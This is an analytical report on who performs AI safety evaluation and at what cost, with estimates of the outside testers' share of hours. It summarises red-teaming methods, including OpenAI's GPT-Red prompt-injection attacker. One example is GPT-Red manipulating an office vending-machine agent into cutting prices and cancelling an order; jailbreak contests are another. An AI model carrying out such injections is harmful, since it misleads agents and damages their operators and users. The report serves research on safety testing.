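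Developers also keep evaluation work in-house to protect secrets. Ahmad and colleagues note that intellectual property or legal concerns can make outside testing impractical. Each additional tester is one more person who could leak an unreleased product, and a non-disclosure agreement helps only after a leak has happened.

Security matters most for hacking tests, which developers often run with safeguards switched off. On its own machines, Anthropic could install software that blocks an escape attempt before the model carries it out. It had to rely on its partners to monitor outside tests, which it paused for a time. But in-house tests can also be unsafe, as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed.

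### What staff still do when they buy a test

A developer that buys a test still does much of the work itself. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI's employees set the first priorities because they see the early results and know how the company built the model.

Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable. A testing firm can report that a model solved 86 hacking challenges, but the developer has to decide whether that is too many. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines its danger thresholds and how it reviews its assessments before releasing a model, but leaves the choice of thresholds and review process to the company. The EU code likewise lets developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

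Much of the job in OpenAI's advertisement for a biosafety red-teaming specialist is managing other people's work. Only one of the ten listed duties closely resembles what an outside red teamer does: assessing how a malicious person might misuse a model. The specialist also looks for gaps that new outside experts could fill, helps choose who enters the biology prize contest, and keeps the contest's questions up to date. Before OpenAI pays a prize, the specialist makes the final judgment of how serious and novel the attack is. The specialist then turns reports into short "risk calls" and works with the policy and legal teams on what to do next.

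So a developer needs at least one expert on its staff to make good use of the experts it hires by the hour.

### When hiring is cheaper

A simple rule covers the financial side. Hiring is cheaper when

*S* < *h* × *r* + *M*

where *S* is what a specialist costs per year as an employee, *h* is the number of hours the developer needs, *r* is the hourly contract rate and *M* is the yearly cost of managing the contract.

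The middle of the salary range for OpenAI's biosafety job is about $239,000, and equity, benefits and overheads might bring the total to $400,000. Contract rates for biosecurity experts don't seem to be public, so we assume $300 an hour, somewhat less than the $400 that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys for AI training work. We also assume that vetting, legal work, briefing and reading the reports cost $20,000 a year in staff time.

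| | 40 hours a year | 1,500 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Contract fees | $12,000 | $450,000 |
| Managing the contract | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total for contracting** | **$32,000** | **$470,000** |
| **Total for hiring** | **$400,000** | **$400,000** |

For 40 hours of work, contracting an expert is cheaper than hiring one unless the expert charges more than $9,500 an hour. One expert in each of 26 fields would cost $832,000 on contract and $10.4 million on staff. Managing the contract costs more than the expert's time, which helps explain why OpenAI set up a standing network.

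At 1,500 hours, hiring saves $70,000 on these assumptions, but the answer is much less certain, because contracting would be $5,000 cheaper if the expert charged $250 an hour. On the original assumptions, the two options cost the same at about 1,270 hours.

Timing can matter more than the rate. Suppose all 1,500 hours fall in the ten weeks before releases. One employee working 40 hours a week could do only 400, so the developer would need four employees at a total of $1.6 million. Evaluation would account for that whole cost unless they had other useful work for the rest of the year. If the work is spread evenly over the year, one employee can do it and still have time to manage outside experts. The formula doesn't count an employee's memory of what earlier models did or an outside tester's credibility.

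### Can AI do the work instead?

In automated red teaming, one AI model attacks another. In a method that OpenAI described in 2024, a language model generated harmful requests, and a second model learned to get ChatGPT to comply with them. The second model was rewarded for attacks that worked and for attacks that were new. Earlier automated attackers tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that didn't work.

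OpenAI's newer system, GPT-Red, is far more capable. It specializes in prompt injection, or slipping in instructions that a model should ignore. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works. For each exercise, it gets a goal, such as making an AI agent leak private data, and one thing it may alter, such as a single web page or email. It drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the response and revises the draft. Software then rejects any attack that breaks the rules of the exercise and checks whether the final version worked. During training, the target models learned to resist while GPT-Red learned to attack, so it had to keep finding new methods.

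This replaces two services that data vendors sell, writing adversarial prompts and grading the replies for the first time. It works best when a program can easily check whether an attack succeeded, such as whether an agent sent a private file to a stranger. Judging whether an answer about a virus would help someone build a weapon is much harder to automate.

#### How people and machines compare

A large comparison favors automation, but its design is weak. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles run by the company Dreadnode, in which users try to break a protected language model. When people used automation on a puzzle, they eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand. But on some puzzles that called for creative reasoning, people who succeeded by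 hand finished about five times as quickly as those who succeeded with automation.

People chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack program are probably more skilled and persistent than average. The researchers also had to guess from the records who had used automation. Their initial rules labeled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual, so people who gave up early were often counted as manual. More than half of the "automated" cases also included work by hand. The study therefore mostly compares people who had help from software to people who didn't.

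AI models have also solved a challenge that only 6% of human participants had solved. *AIRTBench* (2025) reports that three models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each found a different solution. This result comes from a single challenge, which the paper identifies as one of its hardest.

OpenAI tested its GPT-Red system on a copy of a 2025 contest in which people had hidden instructions in material that an AI agent would read. GPT-Red and the people attacked the same model, GPT-5.1, in the same scenarios, none of which GPT-Red had seen in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the system succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red's special training explains only part of the gap. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as the people when it wrote one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target.

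The human success rate probably understates what a crowd can do. Wallace and colleagues describe their measure as an average, so 13% would be the success rate of a typical human attack. If 20 people each had a 13% chance and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 94%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) counted people as a group and found that at least one person had succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and an automated attack had tried. The best attacker's result matters more to a developer than the average, because the developer needs to know whether anyone can succeed.

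GPT-Red has also worked outside a simulation. OpenAI gave it a description of an AI-run vending machine in its office and a simulated copy to practice on. GPT-Red then got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

#### What people still have to do

People still have to think of dangers that nobody has built an exercise for. Wallace and colleagues caution that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, who may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. GPT-Red follows examples and general guidance well, so a person could devise a new kind of attack and use GPT-Red to produce hundreds of variations.

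Someone also has to check the automated grader. When OpenAI replayed the contest's human attacks against the newer GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success. A person checked it and found the attack had failed. One result is easy to check, but a grader with a 1% error rate would make 10,000 errors in a million cases.

Spot checks aren't enough for specialist subjects. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a much smaller attacker model whose developers relied on software to judge whether its attacks succeeded. They acknowledge that human evaluation would have been better, and that for some subjects only a specialist could tell whether a reply was actually harmful. They also didn't train or test the model specifically for languages other than English, and the need to cover other languages is one of the main reasons developers recruit abroad.

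An attacker that helps train a model also provides a poor test of that model. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind typed straight into the chat, then succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But on especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set, according to Wallace and colleagues. OpenAI made these sets difficult on purpose, but the gap is still a good reason to have someone else attack the model as well. OpenAI says it will continue human and third-party red teaming.

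Automation may also move work from contractors to staff. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming model, in order to keep it from criminals, so outside testers can't use it either. Training it took about as much computing power as one of OpenAI's large runs of post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. Few testing firms could pay to train a similar model. A developer that can afford one will probably buy fewer routine prompts from vendors and spend more on the employees who run it.

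Automating routine work could make experts harder to find later. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgment, and warns that careless automation could limit chances to strengthen the human side of the work. Many testers presumably learn by carrying out the simple attacks that AI now does cheaply. Beginners' challenges like Gray Swan's are one way to replace the practice that paid work used to provide.

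## How much evaluation labor is outside permanent staff?

Published figures don't directly show how much evaluation labor comes from outside permanent staff. Developers sometimes report how many outside testers they used but rarely how many hours those testers worked, and they don't appear to publish how many of their own employees work on evaluation. Depending on the assumptions used to fill these gaps, outsiders could supply from 9% to 94% of the hours. I would guess about a third. Most of the uncertainty comes from data vendors, because it isn't known how their contractors' time is split between safety testing and training data.

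### Why the unit matters

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming the model, or about 12.5 hours each. If 100 employees also worked on GPT-5's tests for three months, or 450 hours each, outsiders would make up 80% of the people but only 10% of the hours. At the rates used earlier to compare contracting with hiring, $300 an hour for outsiders and $400,000 a year for an employee, outsiders would account for about 13% of the spending.

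The answer changes again if we count the tests that bear on a release decision. OpenAI used eight main sources of evidence when it rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", its highest level. Four were public benchmarks, two were internal benchmarks, one was an exercise supervised by its own experts, and one was testing by Irregular, the only outside organization to run any of the eight. In biology, OpenAI ran all four of its current tests for the Critical level itself, but it needed outside help to build them. Scientific collaborators supplied the data behind the tests, and a survey of 14 outside experts helped OpenAI set three of the four thresholds.

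Some outside work also arrives too late to affect the decision it concerns. METR told OpenAI that by the time it received access to GPT-5, the best time to act on any serious risks it found from internal use or theft of the model would already have passed. By contrast, two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connections to other services and reported 47 findings, ten of them notable, and OpenAI changed its safeguards before release.

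Page counts are a poor substitute for any of these units, because a team can work for weeks on something that fills half a page. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found two pages of external evaluations in the 122-page card for Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models, less than 2%.

The estimates below are in hours, the best measure of labor. They exclude government institutes because developers don't hire them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 similarly puts the UK institute's tests of hacking safeguards under their own heading, separate from external red-teaming campaigns.

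### What developers disclose

The table lists what developers have published about outside testers for several major models. A dash means no figure appears to be public, and "history" marks models released before 2026.

| Model | Outside testers | Hours | Countries | Organizations named | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 (history) | More than 50 | – | – | Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team became METR | Hours |
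| GPT-4o, 2024 (history) | More than 100 | – | 29 | METR, Apollo Research | Hours; how many testers came from OpenAI's network |
| GPT-5, 2025 (history) | More than 400 | More than 5,000 | – | Apollo Research, Gray Swan, METR, Microsoft, Pattern Labs (now Irregular), SecureBio | Countries; hours for most groups |
| Gemini 3, 2025 (history) | – | – | – | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis, UK AI Security Institute (in the launch post) | Testers and hours; which organization did which tests |
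| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | – | More than 1,000 in a bug bounty | – | – | Whether the testers were outsiders |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | – | – | – | Apollo Research, Gray Swan, Irregular, SecureBio, UK AI Security Institute | Testers and hours; the names of four red-teaming firms |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | About 10 in one biology exercise | About 160 in that exercise | – | Frontier Design Group | Totals for all outside work |

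GPT-5 is the only model in the table with a total for hours, and it is more than a year old. The GPT-6 Astra card describes the outside work in more detail but gives no total.

The Fable 5 figure is weak evidence of how much labor came from outside permanent staff. According to Puresource News, participants in an "internal bug bounty program" spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the model's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. "Internal" could mean that employees did the work, or that Anthropic invited outsiders to a private contest. Anthropic reports that both internal and external red teamers tested the model's hacking safeguards, but this doesn't establish who took part in the bounty program.

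Google discloses less. The AI Agent Index, a public database of AI agents, quotes Google saying that "external raters" help red-team the Gemini app, but Google doesn't name them. They may well work for a data vendor. In the newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz complained that Google's safety documents for Gemini 3 didn't name the outside testers. Google's launch post named several but gave no headcounts or hours.

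Some figures are easy to mistake for counts of safety testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses of the model. For GPT-6 Astra, 25 scientists and biosecurity experts helped OpenAI define threats and choose tests at a two-day workshop.

Microsoft's work on GPT-5 is harder to classify because the testers were outsiders to OpenAI but permanent staff at Microsoft, which is also an AI developer. More than 70 Microsoft security and safety experts tested the model over several weeks. If 70 people had worked full time for three weeks, they would have spent 8,400 hours, more than OpenAI's published minimum for all its outside red teaming. But they probably worked on it part time, and OpenAI doesn't make clear whether its total includes them.

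### Converting hours into full-time jobs

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work one full-time employee does in a year, here about 1,800 hours. For each group *i* of outside testers, let *n* be the number of people and *h* the hours each person works. Then

outside FTE = Σ (*nᵢ* × *hᵢ*) / 1,800

outside share = outside FTE / (outside FTE + in-house FTE)

If 100 experts work 10 hours each, they supply 1,000 hours, or about 0.56 full-time equivalents. A large network whose members may give as little as five hours a year can therefore do less work than one full-time employee.

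The same formula gives the following results for work with disclosed hours, or with enough detail to estimate them.

| Work | Hours | FTE |
|---|---|---|
| All outside red teaming of GPT-5 | More than 5,000 | 2.8 |
| The 19 biology contractors who tested GPT-5's safeguards | About 380 | 0.21 |
| Expert panel for ChatGPT Agent | 21–35 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Novice trial for ChatGPT Agent | About 840 | 0.47 |
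| Crop-disease exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 160 | 0.09 |
| Bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 | More than 1,000 | 0.56 |
| METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic | About 1,100 | 0.61 |
| Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, if all six people work full time | About 3,600 | 2.0 |

These rows shouldn't be added because the 19 biology contractors are presumably part of the GPT-5 total, and some of the Fable 5 hours may be employees' time. The novice trial's figure is based on the assumption that about 84 people each practiced for eight hours and took two one-hour quizzes. The trial therefore used at least 24 times as much labor as the expert panel for the same model.

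An annual figure doesn't show how concentrated the work is. GPT-5's outside testers worked 5,000 hours, which is less than three full-time jobs over a year. If they did those hours in eight weeks, they did as much as 16 full-time employees would in that time, and OpenAI would have struggled to find 16 spare specialists for two months.

### Testing firms

A testing firm's headcount overstates the labor it supplies to developers, because its staff also do other work. METR maintains a catalogue of incidents, Gray Swan runs public contests and a public ranking, and Irregular develops defenses as well as tests. The estimate should include only the hours spent testing developers' models or reviewing their safety work, whether or not the developer pays.

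The firms have disclosed the size of a few teams. Eight SecureBio staff tested ChatGPT Agent, METR has a team of six with access to Anthropic, and Apollo Research assigned six people to its OpenAI pilot. The METR assessment and the Apollo pilot together took about 2.6 FTE. This is a minimum for outside labor because it omits all the work of Irregular, Gray Swan and SecureBio.

For a fuller estimate, we assume that each of these five firms has 30 to 80 staff, or 150 to 400 in total, and that they spend 30% to 60% of their time on developers' models. This gives 45 to 240 FTE, excluding smaller firms and new entrants such as Transluce.

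### Data vendors

Data vendors employ so many people that a tiny share of their time can exceed all the labor counted above. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If they average 10 hours a week for 50 weeks, they work 15 million hours a year, or about 8,300 FTE. If only one hour in 1,000 went to safety testing, Mercor's contractors would supply about 8 FTE, three times the disclosed outside red teaming of GPT-5.

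An hour of vendor work counts toward this estimate only if it helps measure a model's dangerous abilities or its safeguards. Most vendor work doesn't qualify. A banker who writes out how to value a company is usually producing training data, and even if the developer uses that work as a test, the test measures ordinary usefulness. Grading a model's replies to requests for malware does qualify, unless the developer uses the grades only for training.

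The categories overlap because a developer can use the same rubric to test one model and train the next. Developers may also leave this work out of their accounts of outside testing. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview covers crowd workers and external testing under separate headings, so a count of external testers might exclude crowd workers even if they wrote some of the tests.

We assume that vendors have between 30,000 people (Mercor alone) and 100,000 people working in a typical week. If the 900,000 freelancers on Scale's Outlier platform were active at the same rate as Mercor's claimed network, they would add only about 5,400 people, so the upper estimate allows for many more workers at other vendors. We also assume that each person works 10 to 20 hours a week and that 0.5% to 5% of the work is safety testing. The low values give 42 FTE and the high values about 2,800.

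The share of safety testing is the weakest of these assumptions, so it helps to check the result another way. Scale's hacking study used 1,849 human-written prompts. Mercor allowed one contractor 3.5 to 8 hours to write a question that a model would get wrong. At that pace, Scale's set would have taken 6,500 to 14,800 hours, or about 4 to 8 FTE. The low estimate is enough labor for 5 to 12 sets of that size each year, which seems plausible for a handful of large developers. The high estimate is enough for at least 340, which seems far too many, even allowing for contractors who grade replies or attack models live. The true figure is therefore probably much closer to the low end.

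### Low and high estimates

The next table estimates a year of safety evaluation for five large developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. We assume each company has 40 to 200 FTE of in-house staff. Microsoft used more than 70 experts on a single model, which suggests this range is the right order of magnitude, but no developer has confirmed a figure.

The last column shows how the outside share changes when only that row's estimate changes. Every other row stays at the geometric mean of its low and high estimates (the square root of their product).

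| Source of labor | Low estimate (FTE) | High estimate (FTE) | Outside share if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on call and panels | 6 (10 releases at 1,000 hours) | 83 (30 releases at 5,000 hours) | 51–55% |
| Prize contests | 5 (one contest, 4,508 people at 2 hours) | 50 (two contests, 4,508 people each at 10 hours) | 51–54% |
| Testing firms | 45 (150 staff, 30% of their time) | 240 (400 staff, 60% of their time) | 49–58% |
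| Data vendors | 42 (30,000 people, 10 hours a week, 0.5% safety testing) | 2,800 (100,000 people, 20 hours a week, 5% safety testing) | 29–87% |
| In-house staff | 200 | 1,000 | 33–71% |

The low estimates for outside labor add up to about 97 FTE and the high ones to about 3,150. The outside share is 52% with every row at its middle value. It falls to 9% with the low total and the largest in-house staff, and rises to 94% with the high total and the smallest in-house staff.

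That middle value is probably too high, because it includes an assumed 340 FTE of safety testing at data vendors, enough for at least 40 prompt sets like Scale's. If vendors supply 100 FTE instead, the outside share falls to about 35%, which is why I guess a third. Without data vendors, the outside share would be 24% at the middle values, with a range of 5% to 65%.

The result depends most on the figures for data vendors, mainly the assumed share of their work that is safety testing. Changing that assumption from 0.5% to 5%, with everything else at its middle value, raises the outside share of evaluation labor from 36% to 73%. The in-house estimate matters about as much. The experts and panels that system cards describe in most detail hardly affect the result because they work so few hours.

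The contest figures come from Gray Swan's November 2026 contest. Each entrant sent about 1,260 messages on average, so two hours per person is probably too low unless many of them used software. Even so, contests have little effect on the total.

### Is the outside share rising?

The number of outside testers that OpenAI reported doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and then roughly quadrupled by GPT-5. If GPT-4o's testers averaged 12.5 hours each, as GPT-5's did, they worked about 1,250 hours in total, a quarter of the GPT-5 total. But the totals may not cover the same kind of work, because OpenAI asked GPT-4o's testers to explore what the model could do as well as attack its safeguards, while each GPT-5 campaign addressed a specific hypothesis about safety.

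Outside hours can increase without the outside share increasing. If in-house evaluation hours also quadrupled between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the share stayed the same. This is quite possible, since OpenAI grew quickly over that period.

The evidence on whether outside labor has grown since GPT-5 is mixed. OpenAI named five testing firms for GPT-5 and four for GPT-6 Astra, although four unnamed red-teaming organizations also tested Astra. The embedded assessments of autumn 2026 point to more outside work. Apollo's six people could work 3,600 hours in four months, nearly three-quarters of the disclosed total for GPT-5's 400 testers. Developers seem to be adding longer engagements with a few specialists to their short campaigns with hundreds of people. If so, the number of testers could fall while outside labor rises.

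Automation makes the comparison harder. One part of OpenAI's automated red teaming of GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), not counting the models that carried out the attacks. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $400,000, or about 1,300 hours of an outside expert's time at $300 an hour. Automation may reduce the need for routine outside prompts, but it also saves employees' time, so it could raise or lower the outside share.

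The hours of evaluation work done by outsiders probably rose through 2025, and testing firms' share of those hours is probably still rising. There is not enough evidence to say whether outsiders do a larger share of all evaluation work than they did in 2023.

### Which disclosures would help most

Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many hours of safety testing developers buy from data vendors and how many hours their own employees spend on evaluation. If both matched the middle values above, the range for the outside share would shrink from 9–94% to 47–61%, even without better information about experts, contests and testing firms.

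Developers could publish both numbers without revealing much. For each release, a system card could give the hours worked by employees, individual experts, testing firms and vendor contractors, and state whether one group's total includes another's. Work that served both training and testing could have its own line. A rival couldn't learn how a model works from the hours, but might learn something about how the company spends its money.

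Vendors could report how many people are active in a typical week, how long they work and what share of the hours goes to safety tests. The number of registered users is a poor measure of labor, since so few are active at once. Testing firms could publish the staff time they spend on each engagement, as METR did for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. That would also let readers distinguish a three-day test by one person from one by ten.
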